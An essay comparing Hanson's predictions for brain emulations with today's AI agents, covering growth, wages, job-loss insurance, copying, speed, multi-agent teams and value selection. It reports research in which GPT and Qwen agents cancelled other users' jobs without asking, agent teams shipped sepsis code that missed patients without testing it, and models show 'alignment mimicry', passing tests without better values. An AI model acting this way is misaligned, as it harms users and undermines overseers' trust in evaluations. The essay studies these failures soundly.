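The figures for GATE, Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel come from Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, machines do all work by 2034, when world output is ten times as large. Wages rise dramatically, then collapse at some point after full automation. Cunningham complains that the two lowest forecasts effectively assume AI won't improve. That makes them estimates of what existing AI can do, with little bearing on copied workers.

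Korinek has moved towards the higher figures. In 2023 he contributed to a forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, making the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be. In 2026 he told Clearer Thinking that growth might reach double digits because AI may soon improve its own software and chips. More machines would produce more output and also do research that improved all machines. He added that this would require robots as well as software.

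Monthly doublings are much harder to justify. In Korinek and Suh's model, a dollar's worth of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, so it takes two years to pay for itself, and growth reaches 18 percent only because people invest 56 percent of what they produce. For the economy to double every month, machinery would have to pay for itself in about six weeks, even if its owners reinvested all the output. The payback time depends on how fast factories can build factories, and scanned brains help only by designing better factories.

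Growth models are also very sensitive to their assumptions. In a version Hanson tried where technology improves with experience, lowering labour's share from 25 percent to 24.1 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 percent, growth accelerates without limit. If such small changes had this effect, growth would probably have taken off already, since machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, so Hanson was right to prefer his more cautious version.

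Physical limits could also stop a boom. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* considers fast growth that runs into a shortage of land or energy. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a fixed supply of minerals earns a tenth of output, and wages peak after about ten years and then fall to the return on capital, even though some tasks are never automated. Ems and trained networks would both face these limits, because both run on chips that need materials and power.

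### What the economy shows so far

Hanson's 1998 paper cites his projection from past growth, whose median had the world economy starting to double every one or two years "around 2025". That hasn't happened. He warned that the projection was very uncertain, and a delay of a few decades would be small next to the length of the farming era. Still, the projection missed, and the same method produced the forecast of monthly doublings.

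Economists now disagree enough about explosive growth to bet on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records terms that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed in August 2026. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the previous peak excludes rebounds from a recession. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population.

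MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and in all his side staked $60,000 against $240,000. These odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth. At that rate the economy would take about five years to double, so the threshold is far below anything in Hanson's forecast. MacAskill's side would win easily on GATE's path, and within the first quarter if the economy doubled every month. Moll's side can win even if AI transforms many industries, as long as growth stays below the threshold.

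The stakes are better evidence of what people believe than an interview, but they come from only five people, so they are weaker evidence than market prices. Financial prices are also consistent with Moll's view. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which should push up interest rates. Cunningham reported in October 2025 that rates had not risen in this way, though he thinks asset prices are hard to interpret. Forecasters on Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic figures.

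Wages haven't collapsed either. They still make up about 60 percent of output, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. That share has held steady through two centuries of automation. Some economists think it has slipped over the last 20 or 30 years, but most of that period came before language models.

One copy of a leading model runs on 8 to 16 chips, which cost $16 to $32 an hour at $2 an hour per chip, and users share that cost. If such a copy could do everything a $200-an-hour professional does, the argument about running cost implies that professional pay should already be falling fast. The most likely reason it isn't is that the copy can't do the whole job. Epoch AI found that no model met its employee standard on any task. People still check the work, choose what to do next and deal with clients,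 and employers pay for those hours. The wage argument will start to apply strongly when a copy no longer needs people for these tasks.

### What people would live on

If machines take over most work, people will have to live on what they own or on what others give them. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that humans in an em world would be rich as a group, and the same reasoning applies to trained networks. If humans own all the capital and the economy grows, average human income rises even if wages fall to zero, as long as the law still protects their property.

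The problem doesn't show up in averages, because most people own little besides their ability to work. In 1994 Hanson advised them to spread their savings across mutual funds and property, and to save more if they couldn't diversify. He also wanted financial firms to let people sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares. In a footnote, he calls this "the same strategy" people should use to prepare for AI arriving before uploads. The advice applies whichever arrives first, because a worker loses her wage either way.

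Hanson has kept to that view. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, about ten years after his book came out, he said landowners could have insured themselves against the Industrial Revolution by investing in the new factories. Most kept their rural land and missed out. He recommends index funds, which hold a small part of everything, so the owner has a share in whatever grows.

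Replacing a $30,000 wage with a 5 percent return takes $600,000. After full automation, returns might be much higher. The figures in Korinek and Suh's model give a return of 40 percent a year after depreciation. A household could then spend 22 percent of its wealth each year while its wealth still grew 18 percent, as fast as the economy, so about $136,000 would be enough. This is encouraging for people with modest savings, but the model assumes everyone owns the same mix of assets. Someone who had put everything into long-term bonds or an office building might lose most of their money.

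In the Overcoming Bias post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, Hanson proposes a five-step insurance scheme for the many people who have no savings.

1. Define the event. His example is that the share of adults in the labour force falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years, before a set date.
2. Put together a fund of assets from around the world, such as shares, bonds and property, that should hold value whether or not this happens.
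3. Split each unit of the fund into two certificates. One becomes the whole unit if the event happens, and the other becomes the whole unit if it doesn't.
4. Sell the first kind to workers and the second to investors.
5. If the event happens, workers sell their units to pay for living expenses. If it doesn't, the investors earn more than they would have from the fund alone, and workers buy certificates with a later date.

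Suppose investors value the first certificate at 10 percent of a unit. If machines take most jobs, a worker who spent $10,000 on these certificates receives assets that would cost $100,000 today. No insurance company has to promise to pay, because the assets already exist. The plan works for either ems or trained networks, since the trigger depends only on how many people have jobs.

Hanson estimates that insuring against a 1 percent yearly risk of losing a $30,000 job would cost about $300 a year, but that covers only one year's wages. Replacing the wage permanently at a 5 percent return would take a $600,000 payout, which would cost $6,000 a year, a fifth of the worker's pay. If returns after automation were as high as in Korinek and Suh's model, the cost would be nearer $1,400 a year. The insurance could therefore be a small expense or a serious burden, depending on how the economy behaves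 after automation.

Hanson also thinks the prices would serve as a warning, because the first certificate's share of a unit's price would show the chance of the event. That share would probably be higher than the true chance. If the true chance is 10 percent and the fund would be worth three times as much after automation, the first certificate should sell for about 25 percent of a unit's price.

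His trigger would also miss a slower decline. If the labour force shrank by two percentage points a year, it would take twelve and a half years to fall from 35 percent to 10, and the certificates would pay nothing even though most people had lost their jobs. A longer window would cover this case, but the certificates would cost more.

A critic objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that mass unemployment would do less damage if more people had insurance. He says nobody he knows who worries about AI has acted on the idea, and regulations may prevent firms from selling the certificates to workers. He suggests that technology companies buy them for their employees and that cities or regions buy some for their residents. Waiting makes the plan more expensive, because investors will charge more as they come to think the event is likely.

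Governments could also tax the machines. In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them, but noted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich. Ems earn little more than their running cost, while many of the humans receiving the money would own shares. A tax on trained networks avoids this problem because an instance has no income to lose. The companies that own the networks, their shareholders and their customers would bear the cost.

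## Copies, speed and training in a workforce of trained networks

Hanson also predicted how copied workers would organise themselves, from how long a copy would work to which part of a city it would run in. Some of these predictions assume only a worker that its owner can copy like a file. Others depend on ems working like human brains, which tire, age and remember recent events. Companies now run large numbers of AI agents, which are instances of language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, so most of the predictions can be compared with real systems.

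### A few originals in most jobs

Hanson expected employers to find the best people for each job and copy them, so that copies of a few people would do most of the work. In 1994 he thought that if scanning was expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might do almost everything, because the first arrivals would gain a long lead in experience. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggested perhaps 300 people, and the book has a thousand clans. He compared living among copies of so few people to living in a band of foragers, where everyone knows everyone. Someone who met a copy of George at work would already know what Georges are like, although there would be trillions of them.

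Trained networks are even more concentrated. Most people who use AI use models from a handful of companies, and the same model drafts contracts, writes programs and translates, whereas Hanson's lawyers and programmers would come from different originals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that by the end of 2026 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, will write over 20 percent of the public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. But companies replace their leading models every few months, so no model lasts as long as a clan would.

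Hanson predicted in 1994 that members of a large copy family would think alike, which would hurt them in creative trades, though a profession like contract law might prefer standard workers with a shared reputation. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that thinking alike can also hurt performance in much simpler work. In its experiment, each of nine agents could send a request to resource A or resource B, or wait. A group finished the maximum of eight jobs if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B.

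The researchers also showed each agent a number. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, those running a model called Sol tended to make the same choice. In 17 of 24 groups, every request went to A and the group finished six jobs. The other seven groups sent at most two requests to A and finished two to four jobs. The researchers then rearranged the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one. Almost the same share of requests went to A overall, but choices now varied within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs.

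The agents did better only because they had different information. Ems would get some of this variety automatically, because copies of one person have different experiences from the moment they split. Hanson also expected em teams to mix thinking styles, and thought it would feel odd to have several copies of one person on a team. Instances of a trained network start out identical, so someone has to introduce the differences.

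### Spurs and agents

Hanson's case for spurs, which are short-lived copies of ems, starts with mental fatigue. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson writes that fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and rest restores it by 1 percent a minute. A worker therefore needs breaks totaling about a tenth of the day, an hour or two apart, as well as sleep and time off. An employer can avoid paying for most of this time by copying a rested em, letting the copy work for about an hour and then ending it. Hanson estimated that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever a spur learned on the job would be lost.

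Hanson gives the example of a plumber. Each morning a thousand copies of him each do a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The remaining copy remembers a life of two-hour working days. Because the copies work 2,000 hours in total and only one has an evening off, well over 99 percent of the plumber's waking time is work. Hanson also described a software designer who plans a large system and then splits into copies who each work out one part, so that one mind designs everything.

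AI companies now sell something close to this. According to Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start managing* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released products in February 2026 that let a user manage a team of agents working in parallel. The user or a lead agent divides a project into parts and starts an instance for each one. Each instance ends when its part is done.

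Instances of a trained network are short-lived, as Hanson predicted of ems, but for a different reason, since a network doesn't get tired. As the record of a task grows, each step takes more compute and the model tends to miss earlier details, so a fresh instance with a short brief often does better.

An instance usually starts with much less information about the job than a spur would. All thousand copies of Hanson's plumber remember the customer he spoke to that morning. A new instance has only what it learned in training and what is in its brief. Programmers can get closer to a true spur by copying one agent's record into another, but this costs more.

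Instances have one advantage over spurs, which is that a company can save records of the instances' work and train the next model on them. A spur's experience is lost unless someone pays to keep it running.

One use Hanson proposed for spurs carries over less well to trained networks. Suppose a president wants to justify a war with state secrets. A citizen could copy herself, seal her copy in a computer with a copy of the president, and let the two talk. The computer would output only one bit, whether her copy was persuaded. She would believe the answer because it came from someone who was herself an hour ago. Two companies could have an instance of a trained network read one side's confidential documents, answer yes or no, and then end. But the instance wouldn't be a copy of anyone at either company, so both would have to trust the network's maker.

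### Training one worker and copying her

An employer could spread the cost of training an em over a million copies, so it could afford to train a hundred copies of the same em in different ways and keep only the best. Hanson expected employers to want wide variation among trainees but little among workers. If skill followed a bell curve, the best of a hundred would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and every copy sold would start at that level.

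Trained networks work almost exactly this way. All instances of a network share the same weights, so a developer pays for training once. The many attempts a network makes at each problem during reinforcement learning somewhat resemble Hanson's varied trainees.

Developers can also combine skills, which Hanson ruled out for ems. They can train one network on records of both accounting and legal work.

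Ems would have an advantage over today's AI models in work that depends on knowing a particular workplace. An em could spend a year in a firm, learn whom to ask and which rules people ignore, and then be copied with that knowledge. Most firms that use a leading AI model can't retrain it, so they have to write down what it needs to know, and workers often can't put that kind of knowledge into words. Hanson's prediction therefore holds for general skills but only partly for what people learn on the job.

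### Speed at a price

Hanson assumed that an em running twice as fast would cost about twice as much per hour. In 2012 he applied this to speeds up to ten million times human speed. Each hour of the em's own experience would then cost about the same at any speed, so employers could choose the speed that suited each job. An em driving a truck could run slowly, while one operating a small, fast machine would have to run quickly.

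The biggest change would be in management. Hanson imagined a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates, giving levels of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 people. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings to keep each other informed. One em running 21 times as fast could do all their jobs without those meetings. The staff would speed up briefly whenever they had to talk to it. Hanson expected ems to settle at a few standard speeds so that they could talk to each other, and he expected those speeds to become social classes, with the fastest ems at the top.

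AI companies sell faster answers from the same model at a higher price, but extra speed gets expensive much sooner than Hanson assumed. A chip has to read through the model's weights for every round of words it produces, and many users can share each round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reading takes 10 milliseconds and each user adds 0.1 milliseconds. A round with *n* users then takes 10 + 0.1*n* milliseconds and gives each user one word.

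| Users sharing the chip | Words per second for each user | Words per second in total | Chip cost per word, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33 | 6,667 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 67 |

Under Hanson's rule, the last column would be 1 in every row. Here a user who wants answers three times as fast pays 67 times as much per word, and can't get more than 100 words a second at any price. Better chips raise that limit, as does splitting the model across several chips. So does speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few words and the large one checks them together. None of these methods gives a millionfold range of speeds.

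Firms can pay to run a model faster, but the range of speeds is too narrow for anything like Hanson's speed classes, and a firm can't yet buy a manager that runs 21 times as fast as its staff. It can run many copies of the manager at once, have each draft a plan, and pick the best. That helps it choose a strategy, but it still needs the meetings, because each copy lacks the information the others have received.

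Hanson's reason for expecting ems to typically run at a thousand times human speed doesn't apply to networks either. Ems had to be fast enough to finish a career before their jobs changed, and he added that much faster ones would have to live uncomfortably close to everyone they talked to. An instance of a network has no career to finish, and its speed depends on how long customers will wait and how many of them can share a chip.

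### Growing old

Hanson thought ems would have to retire because minds become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. In 1994 he suggested that uploads might go crazy or become unable to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, in which case owners would train copies only from backups made before some critical age. In his later talk he estimated that an em's useful career would last about a century. He expected most working ems to be near the age when people in their line of work do their best.

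Retirement would be cheap because a retired em could run slowly. In Alexander's example, an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed costs 10 cents a year at a thousandth of that speed, so savings of $10 at 1 percent interest would pay for it indefinitely. The retired em would experience about a week every twenty years, and its main worry would be a war that destroyed the data centre.

A trained network doesn't age by working, since its weights don't change. An instance started after the model has answered a billion questions is the same as one started on the first day. But the model's knowledge ends when its training data does, so each month it knows less about current laws, prices and software. An instance also becomes less reliable during a long task as the record of its work grows, so users close it and start a new one. This is similar to Hanson's plan of going back to an early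 backup, but it happens after hours or days instead of centuries.

Companies do retire models, as Hanson predicted for ems, but usually because a newer model makes better use of the same chips. The old model has not deteriorated, so the cause he gave does not apply to networks. Networks also have no equivalent of slow retirement, since the company can store the weights on a few disks and start the model again if anyone wants it.

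Hanson also expected an em to learn about its own future by watching older copies in the same job. It would learn what kind of city it would live in and whether its marriage would last. AI developers similarly run thousands of test instances before a release to find out how later ones will behave. These tests are less reliable when the later instances have to work in teams.

### Where the work happens

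Hanson predicted that most ems would live in a few very large, dense cities. Travel time limits the size of human cities, but ems can meet in virtual reality without moving. The speed of light would still limit how far apart they could be and talk naturally. People take about a tenth of a second to react, and a signal can travel 15,000 kilometres and back in that time. An em running at *s* times human speed could therefore hold a natural conversation over at most about 15,000/*s* kilometres. That is roughly 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 15 kilometres at a thousand times, and about a metre at 16 million times. The fastest ems would therefore pay the highest rents, mostly near city centres. Hanson expected cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of such a city.

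Data centres pack hardware tightly and struggle to cool it, but light delay between workers has little to do with this. A message from an agent on another continent arrives in a fraction of a second, while the agent may take a minute to write it. Delay matters only within a single copy, because a leading model runs on several chips that have to exchange results many times for every word. Those chips need to be in the same building, but different copies can be thousands of kilometres apart.

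Developers therefore build where they can get electricity. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. It expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply. The work is concentrated in a limited number of dense sites, as Hanson predicted, but those sites cluster around power supplies.

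In a review, Steve Fuller thought that computers doing the work of human brains might use more energy than today's whole economy. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that ems would use much less energy than a brain at the same speed, and that he doubted energy would limit an em era of only a year or two. In 1994 he had imagined an upload 7 millimetres tall, running 260 times as fast as a person on 16 watts, which is less than a human brain uses.

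Present hardware is nowhere near that. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 10,000 to 40,000 chips that one em might need would draw 7 to 28 megawatts. Hanson assumed much more advanced computers, including reversible ones, which recover most of the energy in each calculation. But even in a short era, an economy that doubled every month could run short of electricity. Starting from 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, five doublings would bring its use to about as much as the world now generates, unless chips became more efficient just as quickly. The same limit would apply to an economy of trained networks.

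### Stolen minds

Hanson expected ems to be obsessed with mind theft. In 1994 he warned that pirates who obtained a single copy of an upload might duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates into slave labour. Some uploads might insist on physical bodies with skulls that would destroy the brain if anyone broke in. A stolen copy could also reveal secrets or compete with the original, which would waste the money spent on its training.

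The commercial part of this prediction holds for trained networks. Someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow, without paying for the training. The file is also much smaller than an em. A trillion weights at one byte each come to a terabyte, which takes about 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit connection. An em of one to 3.5 petabytes would take 22 to 78 hours.

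A rival can also copy much of a network's ability without taking the file, by training another network on its answers. Hanson's ems could not be copied this way, because talking to a good lawyer every day isn't enough to produce another one. An AI company can refuse to sell to rivals or watch for unusual patterns of use, but it can't hide the answers from its customers.

Some of the "variety of solutions" that Hanson mentioned in 2012 have also appeared. In the one he found most striking, certain ems would let anyone copy them, with a few restrictions, for the cost of their hardware. Other ems could then charge only for how much better they were. Several AI companies publish their models' weights on similar terms, and Hanson's reasoning applies to them unchanged. Suppose a published model does a job worth $10 to a firm for $1 of computing. A better private model whose work is worth $12 can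 charge at most $3, because above that price the firm gains more from the published one.

### A firm made of copies

In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, described a company whose managers and workers are all AI. He had in mind descendants of today's language models that could do basically anything a person can, not emulations of existing people. He was only 25 percent sure that he had the picture roughly right.

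Hanson had already proposed much of what Patel describes. Patel imagines a firm that finds one outstanding engineer, makes as many copies as it can use, and spreads the cost of very deep training across all of them. In 1994 Hanson suggested copying whole teams, and he later expected ems who worked together to start and end together, so that friends would never lose each other. Patel would copy small teams that had already succeeded, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and set them to work on a thousand projects. Both expect firms to become much larger.

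Unlike Hanson, Patel lets minds merge. In his example, a central AI modelled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replaces all 30,000 middle managers with smaller specialised copies of itself, then takes back what they have learned. He expects the copies to pass their internal representations directly to each other, with almost no misunderstanding. Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central mind alone. Hanson's single fast boss also solves the problem of managers who don't know what is happening below them, but it relies on one continuous memory and on conversations in words.

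Patel and Hanson also disagree about loyalty. Patel thinks such a firm would have no conflicts of interest among its staff, because every copy would be working for the firm's profit. He thinks the conflict would instead be between the central AI, which would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. Hanson expected ems to favour members of their own clan, and thought firms would need strong rules to stop them.

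Patel adds that successful companies can't reproduce today because they are made of people, who can't be copied. If a firm is software, its owners can copy the whole organisation, change it a little and see which version does better. Teams of present-day agents can already be copied in something like this way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) released a program that sets up a team from a single file listing each agent's model, role, tools and contacts. Anyone who runs the file again gets the same team, but finding a team worth copying is difficult.

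### Why a team of copies can do worse than one

Srinivasan and colleagues asked whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running the same model. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

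No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice, and used a single agent's choice as their standard.

A manager agent divided the work into eight parts for eight coding agents, which couldn't message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 points or less with the last two. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest, 3 points, on a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations. A company therefore can't predict how a team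 will behave from tests of one instance, or even from tests of a team on another job.

The researchers found a likely cause in the agents' records. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Each coder kept to its own part. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis runs, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, which supports this explanation. The explanation fits the news task less well. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from the records.

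Psychologists have described since the 1960s how human bystanders fail to act when each expects someone else to, so a team of ems would probably have the same problem. Making the workers identical doesn't remove it, because it depends on which part of the job each worker thinks is its own.

Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped in most cases. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve. The statement alone helped less. This suggests that the copies of Hanson's software designer would still need someone in charge of the result, even though they would all remember the whole plan.

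All members of those teams worked towards the same goals. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that shared a resource but worked for different people. In 77 scenarios, they compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message each other.

| Shared resource | What counts as success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
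|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

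In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams. The other models showed much the same pattern overall.

The agents failed in different ways. In the computing-budget scenarios, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, while Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before ordering only about half to two thirds of the time.

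These results count against Patel's idea of a firm without misunderstandings, at least for current models. Messaging sometimes even made things worse. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5 percent of the time when their agents could message each other and 81 percent when they couldn't. The teams without messaging could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them most of what they needed. Patel might reply that his agents would share internal representations instead of messages, but nobody has shown that this would make an agent take responsibility for a shared problem.

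Several of the failures had simple remedies. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on what they heard from relatives, and to book before ending the call. This raised success to 95 percent for Opus 5, compared with 84 percent for a single agent without those instructions across all the clinic scenarios. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages corrected 73 percent of the bookings that Opus 5 teams had previously got wrong. In the budget scenarios, a lead agent helped at every team size, but the largest teams still did worse than a single agent.

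Agents do better on work that divides cleanly. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong post about research that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents searching for software vulnerabilities worked well together because they hardly depended on each other, and coordination became much harder when agents did. Independent tasks also suit spurs, as in Hanson's plumber example, where the copies never have to agree on anything.

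Hanson thought clans would keep their members from arguing or competing with each other, because a clan's unity was valuable. No such rule applies to a model that thousands of customers use at once. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, researchers told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Paliskara and colleagues cite the research as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can easily end up in a turf war. A firm can appoint a lead for its own agents, but when the agents belong to different customers, there may be nobody with the authority to do so, even if they are all copies of the same network.

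## Values and property when workers are not copied humans

Hanson expected competition to change what ems want as well as what they earn. In his 1994 paper, he explains how, then argues that ems would still leave humans and their property alone. He made both arguments about human minds, so they need rechecking for neural networks, which get their values from training.

### How copying selects values

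If children tend to share their parents' values, people who want large families make up a growing share of the population. Hanson gave the example of the Hutterites, a religious group in the US that had averaged nine children per family for a century. Among ordinary people such selection takes many generations, and the world now changes much faster than that. Ems can be copied very quickly, so selection could again keep up with change.

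1. As wages fall, most productive ems refuse further copying, and the few who accept it multiply.
2. Lenders speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are the likeliest to repay.
3. Each copy starts with the original's values almost exactly. Human parents pass on their values much less reliably, and their children also pick up ideas from other people.
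4. The population soon consists mostly of copies of the people who were willing to work for least.
5. After that, values change only as fast as ems change with age or under extreme conditions. Someone might speed this up with the equivalent of drugs or torture, restarting from the same saved copy each time. Hanson didn't advocate this, and thought ordinary people varied enough to make it unnecessary.
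6. Over many rounds, selection favours ems whose choices earn the most for their whole line of copies in the long run.

The surviving ems would not be as poor or as numerous as possible. Ems who copy themselves for company would multiply for a while and then run short of money, while ems reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground from the start. Small differences in growth add up quickly, so leisure would survive only if it improved ems' work enough to cover its cost. Suppose two clans start with equal wealth. One doubles its wealth every month, while the other spends a little more on things it merely enjoys and grows by 90 percent a month. After two years, the second clan holds 23 percent of their combined wealth.

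Selection also favours clans that are calm about ending copies. Suppose it costs $100 to make a copy for a speculative job with a one in ten chance of earning $2,000. A clan that makes a thousand such copies spends $100,000, ends about 900 of them and takes in about $200,000. A clan that regards each ending as a death turns down the work and falls behind. Hanson thought the desire for children would be the hardest value to change, even though children would be a poor investment in a world full of trained adults.

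### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Selection needs variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, a standard list that *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In its experiment, language-model agents earned currency by answering arithmetic problems and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The agents evolved differently in a market that rewarded accuracy than in one that rewarded using few tokens. A simple rule about pay was enough to shape them, even though they had no opportunity to scheme against one another.

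The AI industry meets the three conditions less well. All instances of a model have the same weights, so heredity is perfect but there is no variation, and running a million more copies doesn't change the model's values. Selection has to act on whole models or on the instructions users add to them.

Models do vary, but they may be more alike than you would expect from the number of companies making them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers competing on the same public rankings can reach similar performance and still keep distinct strengths. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when they forecast 568 questions from Metaculus. That figure probably overstates how alike they are, because a surprising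 event makes even unrelated forecasters wrong in the same direction.

A new AI model resembles its predecessors less closely than a copied em resembles the original. Companies mostly train each new language model from scratch. However, *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also reuse data and designs, and make some models by training an existing one further. Hanson relies on this kind of inheritance in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He argues that people are giving AIs a regard for things like friendship, music, law and liberty, and that AIs will pass these on when they help to build better AIs. That is plausible for habits found throughout human writing, but a developer who dislikes one of them can try to train it out of the next model, which would be much harder with a copied brain.

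Copying is unequal, since customers run some models far more than others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a general attitude for their AI assistant, and who tended to imitate users with better results. The population kept fluctuating around a favoured mix of choices and never settled on a single one.

Networks differ most from ems in who receives their earnings. An em can spend its surplus on more copies of itself, so selection favours ems who care about the wealth of their line. A network's earnings go to its owner, who decides how many copies to run. A network that wanted more copies of itself would get them only if wanting them also made it sell better. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that AI has been shaped by users' demands, not by natural selection for survival and reproduction,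 and so has acquired preferences instead of inherent values.

The market might still select values among networks about as effectively as lenders would among ems. Developers can give a model any manner they like, but if it refuses profitable work or lectures its users, customers will move to a rival. On this view, customers select among the variants that retraining produces. But a company can also retrain a popular model because of a safety test, a new law or its founders' scruples, even if no customers are leaving. Customers also have few chances to select, because there are only a few leading developers and each makes only a few releases a year. A single training run, by contrast, makes a huge number of small adjustments towards whatever the developer rewards.

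For now, developers probably have more influence over models' values than the market does. Their influence would shrink if models designed their successors with little supervision, or if competition became so close that no company could afford a principle that lost it money. Neither developers nor customers can select values directly, because they only see behaviour. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* uses the term "alignment mimicry" for the extreme case in which a model gets better at passing the test while its values don't improve. Lenders could misjudge an em too, but they would have long experience of how people behave.

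Hanson now objects to developers having this much control. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the world's dominant culture is drifting away from what helps people thrive, and that competition among digital minds could restart healthy cultural evolution. He thinks keeping such minds servile and tied to present human culture "looks a lot like slavery". A reader replied that it matters greatly which minds people create, and imagined a future of spotless, empty houses left behind by AIs that only wanted to clean. This objection is strong for trained networks because their values need not start anywhere near human ones, whereas selection among ems starts from human values and would take time to wear them away.

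### Caplan's robot-like workers

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, thought Hanson had not followed his own argument far enough. In a June 2016 review on Econlib, he asked why employers who could copy a few hand-picked people wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint. If they did, em life would be roughly the opposite of most of what the book describes.

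Caplan later gave his reasons. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies lived in. Employers could create a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see how much they achieved, and hold every other copy to that standard. Owners would breed ems for docility, as farmers breed animals, so they would have little reason to fear a rebellion. Caplan doubted that ems would be conscious, so he thought this would be a wonderful outcome for humans.

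Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have always varied in how long they work and how submissive they are. American, French and German men worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and economists can still understand them by comparison with people today. In a further post, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he added that the most productive people alive are the best evidence about ems, and that the ones he knows are "not remotely" robot-like.

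Hanson also read up on the economics of slavery, as Caplan had told him to. According to *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, owners relied on pain for work like rowing galleys and picking cotton. In complex jobs, they more often let slaves control the details and keep some income. He found no data on whether buyers paid more for docile slaves. Psychologists group docility with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic workers are less productive.

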